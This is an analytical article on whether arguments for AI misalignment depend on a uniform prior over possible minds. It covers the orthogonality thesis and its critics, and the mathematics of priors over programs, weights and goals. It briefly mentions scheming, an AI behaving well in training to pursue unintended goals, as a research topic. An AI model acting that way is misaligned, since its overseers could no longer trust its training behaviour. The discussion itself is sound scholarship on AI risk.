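# Uniform priors over possible minds and algorithms in arguments about AI

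## The argument that an AI is a random draw from possible minds

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a uniform prior over possible minds is the assumption that an AI nobody has built yet is equally likely to have any conceivable mind. People rarely state this assumption outright. It is usually part of the following argument about whether powerful AI systems will want what people want.

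1. There is a vast space of possible minds.
2. Acceptable goals, meaning goals that people could safely live with in a powerful AI whatever their exact content, fill a tiny part of that space.
3. Intelligence does not favour that part. A clever mind is no likelier to have acceptable goals than a dull one.
4. So a highly intelligent AI will almost certainly have goals that fall outside it.

The opening premises describe how many possible minds there are and what they are like, but the conclusion is about probability ("almost certainly"). To reach it, the argument needs another premise: that building an AI resembles drawing a mind from the space of possible minds, with each mind equally likely. The dispute is about how much of the conclusion comes from this added premise and whether it is justified.

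### Priors, measures and a die

Before a die lands, most people give each face a probability of 1/6. That is their prior, the probability they hold before seeing some piece of evidence. If a friend sees the result and says it is even, the probability of each odd face falls to 0 and that of each even face rises to 1/3. These new probabilities are the posterior. The prior in this example is uniform because it gives every possibility in a stated list the same probability.

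When the possibilities form a continuous space, like the points on a dartboard, a uniform prior gives equal probability to regions of equal size. This requires a rule for how large each region is, which mathematicians call a measure. On a dartboard the measure is area, and on a die it is the number of faces, but there is no obvious measure for possible minds.

A casino inspector who has measured a die and watched it roll a hundred thousand times can give each face a probability of 1/6 because the faces come up about equally often. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar die, which may well be loaded, can also answer 1/6 by using the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing known favours one over another. Only the inspector has learned something about the die, and nobody is in the inspector's position with respect to minds, because nobody has watched a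 long run of them being drawn from the space of possible minds.

In symbols, let $M$ be the space of minds, $A$ the minds in it with acceptable goals, $S$ the highly intelligent ones and $\mu$ the measure. A uniform prior gives $P(A) = \mu(A)/\mu(M)$, which is tiny if the premise about acceptable goals is right. The conclusion, though, concerns intelligent minds only, so the quantity that matters is

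$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{\mu(A \cap S)}{\mu(S)}.$$

The premise that intelligence does not favour acceptable goals amounts to $P(A \mid S) = P(A)$, which means that intelligence and acceptable goals are statistically independent. A uniform prior does not guarantee this, because even if all minds are weighted equally, the intelligent ones could cluster around certain goals. But the argument can hold without exact independence. If acceptable minds are one in $10^{30}$ and intelligence makes acceptable goals a million times likelier, the chance that an intelligent mind has acceptable goals is still about one in $10^{24}$. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on acceptable minds being a tiny share of possible minds, and the size of that share depends on the measure used.

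The claim that there *exists* a highly intelligent mind with terrible goals doesn't depend on a probability measure $\mu$ over minds. It stays true under any weighting, just as a die can land on six whether it is fair or weighted so that six comes up once in a million rolls. A fairly clean test for claims in the literature is therefore whether they would change if someone reweighted the space of minds.

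### What the founding texts claim

The image of a space of minds owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning about advanced AI. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) said that asking what AIs will be like is a trick question, because "AI" doesn't name a natural class the way "human" does. He drew a map on which all humans fit into one small dot, since a sexually reproducing species cannot vary much. Around the dot he put minds that are smarter than ours but that we would still recognise as people, then the minds such people might grow into, and then everything else.

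He then considered only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are roughly $2^{10^{12}}$ of these, a number with about 300 billion digits. Yudkowsky wrote that any statement of the form "all minds do X" therefore has that many chances to be false, and any statement of the form "at least one mind does X" has that many chances to be true.

His conclusion was about which kinds of mind can exist, although the word "chances" suggests probability. He wanted readers to stop generalising about all minds and to discuss what a particular mind does because of how it is made. The essay doesn't establish how common any kind of mind is, and the size of the space can't establish it either. Suppose only one design in $10^{1000}$ has some property, such as being kindly or murderous. The number of designs with that property would still have about 300 billion digits, but a random draw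 would in practice never produce one.

Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A brilliant AI might thus care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allowed for exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

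Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is also a claim about what can exist. He described each pairing of intelligence and goal as a logically possible agent, and added in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal we like, including one that respects humans. He also thought people might be able to predict an AI's goals before it exists, which they could not do if those goals were drawn at random. If its designers are competent, he wrote, we can infer something about what it will pursue from who they are and what they want it to pursue.

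Bostrom made a separate claim about likelihood in the same paper. He thought it "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. That is a judgement about engineering, not a uniform prior, since it puts extra weight on simple goals. Whether it is right depends on what is easy to build.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended the thesis at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He first conceded that it is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He set those aside, along with goals too complicated for any agent to use, and argued that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any of the rest. His main argument, which doesn't involve counting minds, is that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there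 is some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. They must also believe that no training could instil G, and that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every motivation to build such an algorithm would fail. Armstrong found this extraordinarily hard to accept.

For systems that people could actually build, Armstrong argued for the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what an agent's goals could be. He expected any real AI to come from a specific team with specific methods and goals in mind, and thought those methods would probably focus on "a narrow target in the space of goals". For designers, he thought, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals. In an earlier draft, posted online as *General purpose intelligence*, he said he was arguing against people who feel that a smart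 enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine.

Unlike Bostrom, Armstrong reasoned that human goals are the easiest to try to implement, because people understand them best. The two therefore lean in opposite directions on which goals an AI is likelier to end up with. Both can consistently accept the same thesis because it doesn't cover how likely different goals are.

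### Whether the classic argument rests on counting

*Counting Arguments and AI*, by SE Gyges, makes the fullest accusation that the founding texts argue from a random draw, although those texts may claim only possibility. A counting argument infers that X is more likely because there are more possibilities of kind X. Gyges begins with a version popular among creationists, who count the ways to arrange the amino acids in a protein, observe that hardly any of them work, and conclude that nature could not have found a working one by chance. Gyges compares this to insisting that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. The mistake is to treat the protein as a single fresh draw. Evolution keeps what works and modifies it, so each step starts close to something that already functions.

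Gyges thinks the case for near-certain AI catastrophe has the same structure, with dangerous minds in place of useless proteins. A neural network actually drawn at random would be untrained, and untrained networks output noise or nothing at all.

Part of Gyges's evidence is how heavily Yudkowsky's 2008 essay emphasizes size. Gyges then quotes a 2013 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we would see as worthwhile with the galaxy. (A utility function ranks outcomes numerically by how much an agent wants them.) The most recent example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to be aligned with ours however its makers trained it. Gyges argues that this phrase makes sense only if the writer is comparing the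 sizes of two spaces. Gyges also expects the reply that orthogonality was only ever about what is possible, and calls it a motte and bailey, which means asserting a bold claim and then retreating to a modest one when challenged.

The reply still has good textual support. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page whose LessWrong version Gyges attributes to Yudkowsky, describes the thesis as a statement that "there exists at least one possible agent" of the relevant kind. The thesis leaves open what a human researcher would want to build, and the same space contains nice AIs. It is supposed to follow in practice that people can build a nice AI, but that they can also botch the attempt, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice on its own. The page does include a version of the counting passage, this time with a million bits, but with the admission that the argument is generic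 enough to apply to any property of a mind.

The defenders are right about the thesis itself. Gyges has a better, though incomplete, case against some of the later statements. The 2013 sentence is a conditional about what would happen *if* someone generated a utility function at random, and one can accept it while expecting nobody to do so. The 2025 sentence is a flat claim about probability, which logical possibility alone can't support. Gyges concludes by elimination that the claim rests on counting possibilities, on the ground that those who hold the view have no other reason to offer. That is disputable. In an online discussion, one commenter quoted a summary Yudkowsky had written for the economist Bryan Caplan, which runs from "AIs are not automatically nice" to the conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. The commenter objected that this shows only that AI might be misaligned,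 not how likely that is. Someone else pointed out that in the very next sentence of the original, Yudkowsky says there are "further reasons" why the problem might be hard. Those reasons may be bad, but a critic still has to go through them before concluding that the argument rests on counting possibilities.

### Three readings and two small polls

That discussion took place under a post of May 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good on the basis of evidence and who often fund or work on AI safety. Sasha Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (the number in the title later grew to 2.75), was less concerned with what Bostrom and Armstrong had meant than with what their readers took away. Cooper separated three claims that go under the one name:

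- **Possible.** Almost any set of motivations could in theory accompany high intelligence, so AI will not *necessarily* be friendly.
- **Substantially likely.** There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, and caution is wise until we can be very confident that it won't be.
- **Statistically independent.** Intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so that learning how intelligent an agent is tells you nothing about what it wants.

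Only the independence reading leads to the four-step argument, and it does so only if we also assume that acceptable motivations are a very small fraction of the possible ones and that the AI is a random sample. Cooper objected that people defend the possibility reading and then proceed as if they had established one of the others, even though arguments for possibility have virtually no bearing on likelihood. That objection seems right for anyone who already thought a misaligned AI was possible. But the thesis should change a great deal for someone who was sure that an intelligent machine must be moral, and Armstrong was addressing such a person.

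Cooper partly blamed the word "orthogonal". Statisticians who explain it online tend to define it as "uncorrelated", which is the independence reading. Pablo uses both senses in consecutive sentences of *Orthogonality thesis*, the forum's reference entry. Pablo writes in one that intelligence and motivation are "not mutually interdependent", and in the other that an agent could in principle combine any level of ability with any ultimate goals.

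Several prominent writers appear to have taken the strong reading. Cooper's examples include a paper on resilient foods that cites Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary", and a comment by Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. Unless there is a specific reason to think we will be sampling from a tiny section of an enormously broad space, Miles asked, "why should we believe we will hit the target?" Here Miles explicitly treats random sampling as the default, so anyone who expects something better has to argue for it. In another forum thread, *orthogonality is expensive*, a commenter suggested that people who argue for likely doom really mean that a generic AI made by humans will lack recognisably human values. Supporting that claim requires evidence about what human engineering produces.

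Cooper ran two polls to see how widespread the confusion was. The first asked what the thesis implies about the relationship between intelligence and terminal goals (another name for final goals), and 14 of 16 respondents chose "there is no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship". Someone objected that "no relationship" might just mean "no strict logical implication", which is the possibility reading. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 respondents picked options that describe theoretical possibility. But early in that poll a commenter had said that the no-statistical-relationship option was clearly false, which presumably discouraged others from choosing it.

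The polls drew 29 answers in total, and the results point in opposite directions depending on the wording. Cooper acknowledged that the sample was small and guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis hold the independence reading, a range so wide that it is almost impossible to prove wrong. The polls are decent evidence that the wording confuses people, but they don't show how many believe an AI is a random draw.

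The comments below the post are in some ways more useful, because a commenter whom Cooper addressed as Steven deliberately defended the independence reading there. Steven more or less accepted that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated if one imagines picking an algorithm out of all the intelligent ones that could exist. Cooper replied that a statistical relationship was hard to understand without imagining the space populated with actual instances, and gave the example of age and death, which most people would agree are related however many possible old people one can conceive of. Steven answered that questions about intelligence in the abstract differ from questions about the algorithms future programmers will actually create, and he sketched a finite set of programs over which the abstract question would make sense.

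Another participant, who disclaimed expertise, said that a uniform prior is fairly normal in theoretical computer science. Someone replied that whether a uniform prior has zero information is "a disputed position in philosophy", and that even if it does, "we have lots of information to update with here", for instance that programmers will want their systems to have certain motivations and will not want to be killed.

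Someone can hold one of these objections without the other. They might accept equal weights as a starting point but think that what we know about programmers far outweighs them. Another person might think we know very little about how AI goals will turn out, but reject equal weights even as a starting point.

Steven's appeal to a set of algorithms first requires specifying what is being counted. It could be programs, behaviours, network weights or goals, and a region that is tiny in one of these spaces need not be tiny in another. Once that is settled, there is still the question of whether ignorance justifies equal probabilities at all. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild uses the usual name, the Problem of the Priors, for the general question of which norms, if any, favour one prior over another. People who assign equal weights may also be claiming a good deal about the world that they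 never meant to claim, and it is far from obvious what anyone could predict about an agent whose goals really were random. Another question is how far the programmers' wishes should change the estimate.

The remaining questions concern the systems that people train. Researchers have argued over whether counting possible goals gives any reason to expect scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to advance a goal its developers did not intend. Experiments can measure which solutions training favours among the many that fit the data. Researchers can also compare the behaviour of the many systems already trained with what their developers intended.

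## Saying what is counted: programs, behaviours, weights or goals

In a comment on Cooper's post, Steven Byrnes, who defended the independence reading in the 2022 discussion, suggested a way to give "a random intelligent algorithm" a definite meaning. He proposed taking every possible one-megabyte source-code file, selecting the intelligent ones by some workable definition, and discussing the properties of that set. A megabyte is 8,000,000 bits, so there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ such files, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Because the set is finite, one can coherently give every file that passes the same probability.

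Byrnes wrote that human programmers are not sampling uniformly from the intelligent algorithms ("I sure hope!"), and he based his pessimism about AI on other arguments. His proposal is still useful because it shows how much one has to specify before "uniform over possible minds" means anything.

### What a test of intelligence has to settle

To count programs, we first have to choose a language, because a file of bytes does nothing until a computer interprets it in one. We then have to define the test by specifying a list of tasks, a pass mark, the computer's memory and a time limit for each program.

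The time limit is hard to do without. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treated minds as programs and programs as whole numbers, and described a procedure that goes through the numbers one by one and keeps those that encode a mind. He saw an obstacle in Rice's theorem, the result in computer science that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. He got round it with an arbitrary time limit. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes that the theorem generally settles whether one can decide if a machine is intelligent or moral, so the obstacle may be smaller than Yampolskiy thought. Either way, a time limit ensures that the test finishes, but it also changes which programs pass, since a program that needs a year to reach a brilliant answer will fail a one-hour test.

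The choice of tasks matters more, because it can tie intelligence to goals before any programs are counted. People usually assess AI systems by setting them tasks, which favours programs that do what they are asked. A highly intelligent program whose only goal was to count grains of sand would fail such a test, unless it had worked out that passing would let it count more sand.

More abstract tests have the same problem. The measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 scores an agent by the reward it collects across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the lowest possible score goes to an agent that *minimises* reward. This agent is as skilful as the top scorer, because swapping high and low rewards turns either into the other. A pass mark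 on this scale would therefore exclude some extremely capable minds, along with the incompetent ones, purely because of their goals.

The weights on the environments are also a problem, because they depend on the choice of a universal machine, a computer that can run any program and serves here as the programming language. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable way of behaving, including "do nothing", some choice of machine puts its score as close as you like to the maximum. For "do nothing", the machine gives most of the weight to an environment that works normally while the agent does nothing and gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. Still, even a mathematically exact definition of intelligence leaves open a choice that affects which minds count as intelligent.

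An examiner could try to be neutral by first identifying each program's goal and then measuring how well the program achieves it. That would require a rule for inferring a program's goal, and finding one is a separate problem.

### The smallest example: a unit with three weights

Modern AI systems are neural networks, and what a network does depends on a long list of numbers called weights. One could also draw the weights at random, or ignore them and draw the behaviour at random. The two methods give behaviours different probabilities, even for a network small enough to work through by hand.

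Take a single threshold unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$$

and outputs 0 otherwise. There are four possible inputs and two possible outputs for each, which makes $2^4 = 16$ conceivable functions. Two of them are constant, because they give the same output whatever the input. If all 16 functions are equally likely, a constant function has probability 2/16, or 12.5%. Exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, has probability 1/16.

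Now draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ independently and uniformly from the interval $[-1, 1]$ instead. The possible weights fill a cube of volume 8. For the unit to output 0 on every input, all four of these must hold:

$$b \le 0,\quad b + w_1 \le 0,\quad b + w_2 \le 0,\quad b + w_1 + w_2 \le 0.$$

Write $c = -b$, so that $c$ runs from 0 to 1. For a given $c$, both $w_1$ and $w_2$ must lie between $-1$ and $c$, which is a square of area $(1+c)^2$. The last condition cuts off the corner of the square where $w_1 + w_2 > c$, a triangle of area $c^2/2$. The probability of "always 0" is therefore

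$$\frac{1}{8}\int_0^1 \left[(1+c)^2 - \frac{c^2}{2}\right] dc = \frac{1}{8}\left(1 + 1 + \frac{1}{6}\right) = \frac{13}{48}.$$

Reversing the sign of all three weights turns "always 0" into "always 1", so "always 1" also has probability 13/48. Together, the two constant functions have probability 26/48, or about 54%.

Exclusive-or drops to zero because no weights can produce it. It would need $b + w_1$ and $b + w_2$ both to be positive, which implies $2b + w_1 + w_2 > 0$. But it would also need $b \le 0$ and $b + w_1 + w_2 \le 0$, which imply $2b + w_1 + w_2 \le 0$. The same integration gives the rest of the table.

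| Functions | How many | Equal weight on functions | Equal weight on $w_1, w_2, b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0, always 1 | 2 | 12.5% | 54.2% |
| "Both inputs are 1" and its opposite | 2 | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| Exclusive-or and its opposite | 2 | 12.5% | 0% |
| The other ten | 10 | 62.5% | 41.7% |

Both columns of percentages are uniform priors over the same little machine, and neither rests on any information about what the machine is for.

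Even "uniform over the weights" is not specific enough, since the interval $[-1, 1]$ was an arbitrary choice. If $b$ is drawn from $[-10, 10]$ instead and the other two weights stay as they were, the probability of a constant function rises to 95%. Removing $b$ altogether lowers it to 25%. The 25% follows from a theorem in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019). If a unit has $n$ inputs, no $b$, and weights as likely to be positive as negative, the number of input combinations on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $2^n - 1$. With seven inputs, "always 0" therefore has a probability of 1/128, whereas equal weight on all $2^{128}$ functions of seven inputs would give it about 3 in $10^{39}$.

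Much older paradoxes in geometry involve disagreements of this size. In experiments on larger networks with random weights, some functions are also vastly more probable than others.

### How equal programs become unequal behaviours

The same effect applies to the megabyte files. Two files with different text can behave identically, so giving every file equal weight generally does not give every behaviour equal weight.

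Suppose the language is self-delimiting, meaning that the computer can tell from the bits themselves where the program ends and reads no further. If a behaviour needs $k$ bits of code and a file has $N$ bits, then the remaining $N - k$ bits can be anything at all. That makes $2^{N-k}$ files with this behaviour out of $2^N$, a share of

$$\frac{2^{N-k}}{2^N} = 2^{-k}.$$

A behaviour that needs k bits of code has a share of approximately $2^{-k}$ of the files, whatever their size. The share is only approximate because longer programs may produce the same behaviour and add to it. A behaviour that needs 1,000 bits is therefore about $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely as one that needs 1,010. The test of intelligence doesn't alter this ratio, provided both behaviours pass. So someone who gives equal weight to every intelligent one-megabyte program strongly favours behaviours that take little code,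 perhaps without noticing.

This depends on the language allowing leftover bits that have no effect. A Python file with random bytes at the end will normally fail to run. In a language where every bit affected what the program did, equal weights on programs would be equal weights on behaviours.

Giving programs equal weight can give their outputs very unequal weight. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2014) shows this for Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The paper covers all 26,559,922,791,424 machines with five states and two symbols, counting each machine equally, using symmetries to reduce the computation and stopping each run after 500 steps. The machines that halted produced 99,608 different strings of 0s and 1s, so equal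 weight on strings would have given each one about 0.001%. Instead, the strings "0" and "1" got 17.5% each, roughly 17,000 times as much, and the six strings of one or two digits together got three quarters of the total. These machines are far too small to be minds, but the computation is a complete count of a space of programs, which nobody will ever have for the megabyte files.

The general result behind such numbers is the coding theorem, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, take as their starting point. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, a quantity that computer scientists call its Kolmogorov complexity. If random bits go into a universal machine, the probability $P(x)$ of getting $x$ satisfies

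$$2^{-K(x)} \le P(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+c},$$

where $c$ does not depend on $x$. The shortest program thus accounts for a good part of the probability, and all the longer ones add at most a constant factor.

Dingle and his coauthors derived a looser upper bound for systems that are not universal machines, and it held up well for several of them. In the folding of short RNA molecules, for example, fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes account for half of all sequences, and the common shapes are simple. But a map can send most inputs to a few outputs without favouring simple ones. When they built a map from a random matrix of numbers, a similarly small share of outputs accounted for more than half of the inputs, and simple outputs had no advantage. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, which systems have the bias is still an open question.

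Dingle and colleagues warn that although each simple output is likelier than each complex one, complex outputs may still be likelier as a class, because there can be so many more of them. If every unacceptable goal took ten bits more to write than every acceptable one, each would be 1,024 times less likely. But if there were also a million times as many unacceptable goals, the odds that a random goal was unacceptable would still be nearly a thousand to one. Acceptable goals may not even be the shorter ones. Bostrom's guess about the decimals of pi, if it holds for code length, suggests they are longer. Counting programs therefore doesn't settle whether a random AI would be dangerous, because the answer depends on how many acceptable and unacceptable goals there are *at each length of code*, not just in total, and nobody has measured that.

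### Counting goals directly

Goals are harder to count than programs, behaviours or weights. Giving each goal equal probability is therefore not simpler than starting from code, even though the orthogonality thesis and the worry about AI are both about goals.

A program need not specify a goal. A chess program may choose moves to maximise an explicit score, or it may just follow a long list of rules that happen to win games. One can always invent a utility function that gives top marks to whatever a program does, so even a program that prints "hello" perfectly maximises one. A prior over programs therefore gives a prior over goals only when combined with a rule for which goal, if any, each program has. Without a shared rule, two people could agree on the probability of every file in Byrnes's list and still disagree about how many have the goal of counting sand.

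The other difficulty is how finely to divide goals up. Yampolskiy gives an example in his proof that there are infinitely many minds. Take a mind whose favourite number is $N$, copy it, and change the favourite number to $N + 1$. If a single fact is enough to make a different mind, as he assumes, then this is a new one, and the process never has to stop. (He offers another proof in which each mind is a nanosecond slower per step than the last.)

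This proves that the set is infinite, but it also shows how little you can learn from a raw count of minds. Someone who wanted acceptable minds to be common could give each of them a million possible favourite numbers and allow every other mind only one. The number of acceptable minds would rise a millionfold without any change in what they would do to people. Yampolskiy's remark that human minds are a small subset of constant size in an infinite landscape has the same problem. It is true of the humans who have lived so far, but there are also infinitely many possible minds that are human in every respect except their favourite number, at least if there is no limit on how large a number a mind can hold.

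### Why infinitely many programs cannot be equally likely

Yampolskiy's set of minds is countably infinite, meaning the minds can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. No uniform prior exists over such a set, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose each mind has the same probability $p$. If $p$ is greater than zero, enough minds together have a total probability above 1. If $p$ is zero, all the minds together have a total probability of zero.

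The argument assumes countable additivity, the standard rule that the probability of an infinite list of separate possibilities is the sum of their individual probabilities. If we drop that rule and require only that finite sums come out right, every mind can have probability zero while the whole set has probability 1. But equal weights then no longer determine how probable a kind of mind with infinitely many members is, which is what people want to know. The long-run fraction of minds of that kind in a list doesn't settle it, because that fraction depends on the order of the list. Half of the whole numbers are even if we list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If we instead list two odd numbers for every even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, every number still appears exactly once, but a third of them are even.

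Byrnes capped the program length at a megabyte, which makes a uniform prior possible, but the longest programs then dominate it. There are $2^n$ strings of exactly $n$ bits and only $2^n - 1$ shorter ones (counting the empty string), so just over half of all strings of up to $n$ bits have the full length. About 99.9% have one of the ten longest allowed lengths. Raising the cap by one bit makes the strings of exactly $n$ bits a minority.

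Whether the cap on program length matters depends on whether files can contain unused code. In a self-delimiting language, many of the longest files are short programs followed by junk, so a behaviour whose shortest program is $k$ bits long keeps a share of about $2^{-k}$ whatever the cap. In a language without junk, a typical program is about as complicated as the cap allows, so choosing a cap of one megabyte rather than two would need a justification.

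Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the field, found a way to do without the cap in 1964. Feed a universal machine an endless supply of fair coin flips and ask how likely it is that the output begins with a given string $x$. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the subject, gives the formula as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-l(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the programs $p$ that make the machine $U$ print something starting with $x$, and $l(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. A particular program of 10 bits has a chance of 1 in 1,024 of turning up in the flips, and one of 11 bits has half that chance. This is a length-weighted prior, which halves a program's probability for each extra bit. The total never exceeds 1, because no program in the sum is the beginning of another, so any sequence of flips starts with at most one of them.

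The prior is still uniform over sequences of coin flips, but it isn't uniform over programs, and no prior over infinitely many programs could be. At most a thousand programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, at most a million can each have a probability of one in a million or more, and so on. Sufficiently long programs must therefore be improbable on *any* prior. But a prior could still favour longer programs up to a billion bits and only then begin to fall. The halving of probability with each extra bit comes from the coin flips and is not a mathematical requirement.

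### The dependence on a programming language

A drawback of Solomonoff's prior is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. One language may have a built-in command for something that takes pages of code in another.

The usual reply is the invariance theorem. Any universal language can run programs written in any other through a translator, so the shortest program for a given output is longer in the first language than in the second by at most the length of the translator. That length is a constant, and it hardly matters for very long programs. But it appears in the exponent when program lengths are converted to probabilities, so even a short translator can allow a large difference. A translator of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, allows probabilities to differ by a factor of $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$. If acceptable minds were one in $10^{30}$ in one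 language, they could be common in another.

It is easy to design a programming language that gives a chosen AI a high prior probability. For example, in a new language, the program "0" could run a kindly AI, and "1" followed by any program in the old language could run that program as before. The new language can do everything the old one could, and each old program is only one bit longer, but the kindly AI now has a prior probability of at least one half. A pessimist could use the same method to favour an AI whose goal is to count sand.

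Most people would say that this language is cheating and that we should use a natural one. Leike and Hutter describe attempts to define "natural", none of which has succeeded. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, hoping that the ranking would settle into a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that have a short translator to and from some reference machine. That would rule out the rigged language if the kindly AI needs a long program on the reference machine, but it leaves open which machine should be the reference.

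Defenders of the prior argue that predictions stop depending on the choice of machine as the data grow, so the choice is a problem only for short sequences. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes this argument and also suggests putting existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data so that the sequence is never short. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) cautions that invariance between two such priors is "a long way from saying" that they make the same predictions. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, so its defenders recommend computable approximations, but according to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), no computable approximation behaves in the long run as the exact prior does. Defenders therefore can't appeal to long-run agreement to answer the objection about the choice of machine and also rely on approximations to answer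 the objection that the prior can't be computed.

Even if the appeal to evidence works for prediction in general, it does little to support the argument that an AI is a random draw from possible minds. In that argument, the prior alone has to make the conclusion nearly certain, before anyone looks at how a particular AI was built, and this is where the choice of language matters most. One could follow the treatise's advice and start from everything people know about software, training methods and the companies that use them. The language would then matter less, but the conclusion would depend mostly on that knowledge and hardly at all on the size of the space of minds.

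## Whether ignorance justifies equal probabilities

Someone who knows nothing about how people build AIs might say that equal weights are the only honest starting point, because any other weights would favour some minds without a reason. Philosophers and mathematicians have argued over this idea for two centuries, mostly using examples about countries, cubes and glasses of wine.

### Laplace's cases and Keynes's countries

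According to *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, so long as the cases are "equally possible". By that he meant cases "whose existence we are equally uncertain of", so under his definition, being equally uncertain about the cases is enough to give them equal probabilities.

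In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference and argued against it. In one of his examples, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. If we treat the three possibilities as equally likely, the probability that he comes from France is 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain together make up the British Isles, so we could instead treat France and the British Isles as equally likely. The probability of France is then 1/2, even though we have learned nothing new about the man.

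Keynes's remedy was to forbid applying the principle to a possibility that divides into others of the same kind. "The British Isles" contains two of the countries on the list, so it can't be treated as a single alternative to France. This rules out the 1/2, but we still have to decide what "the same kind" means. Great Britain contains England, Scotland and Wales, which are countries too, and if we list them separately, France drops to 1/5. The problem is worse for minds, because Yampolskiy's trick of changing a favourite number lets us split any mind into as many as we like.

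### Chords, cubes and a hundred scales

Keynes's restriction is even harder to apply to continuous quantities, because they have no smallest parts to count. The best-known example is Joseph Bertrand's. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle of radius 1, and we want to know how likely a randomly chosen chord of the circle is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

A chord at distance $d$ from the centre has length $2\sqrt{1-d^2}$, and the triangle's sides have length $\sqrt{3}$, so the chord is longer when $d < 1/2$. The answer therefore depends on how we spread probability over $d$, and there are several natural ways to do it.

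- Pick two points on the circumference and join them. Turn the triangle so that one of its corners sits on one of the points. The chord is longer than a side if the other point lands on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circumference. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, then a point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Now $d$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the probability is 1/2.
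- Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer if the point falls within a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that the problem was badly posed, and he blamed the infinities involved. Keynes's countries show that infinity isn't essential to the trouble.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a version with less geometry. A factory makes cubes with sides of anything up to 1 metre, and we want the probability that the next cube's side is at most 1/2. If side length is uniform, the answer is 1/2. If volume is uniform, it is 1/8, because a cube with half the side has an eighth of the volume. (Using the area of a face gives 1/4.) In general, if we make the $k$-th power of the side uniform, we get

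$$P(\text{side} \le 1/2) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

Minds may well differ in a hundred respects. Suppose we score a mind from 0 (ideal) to 1 (terrible) on each of 100 scales, and call it acceptable if its worst score is at most 1/2. Under a uniform prior over the combinations of scores, the probability that a mind is acceptable is about one in $10^{30}$, because it has to land in the better half of every scale. Under a uniform prior over the worst score, the probability is one in two. This is van Fraassen's cube again with $k = 100$, which would be an artificial exponent for a box but here is the number of scales. Giving equal weight to all combinations in effect assumes that the scales vary independently, and ignorance about minds is no evidence for that.

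### Jaynes and the symmetry of a problem

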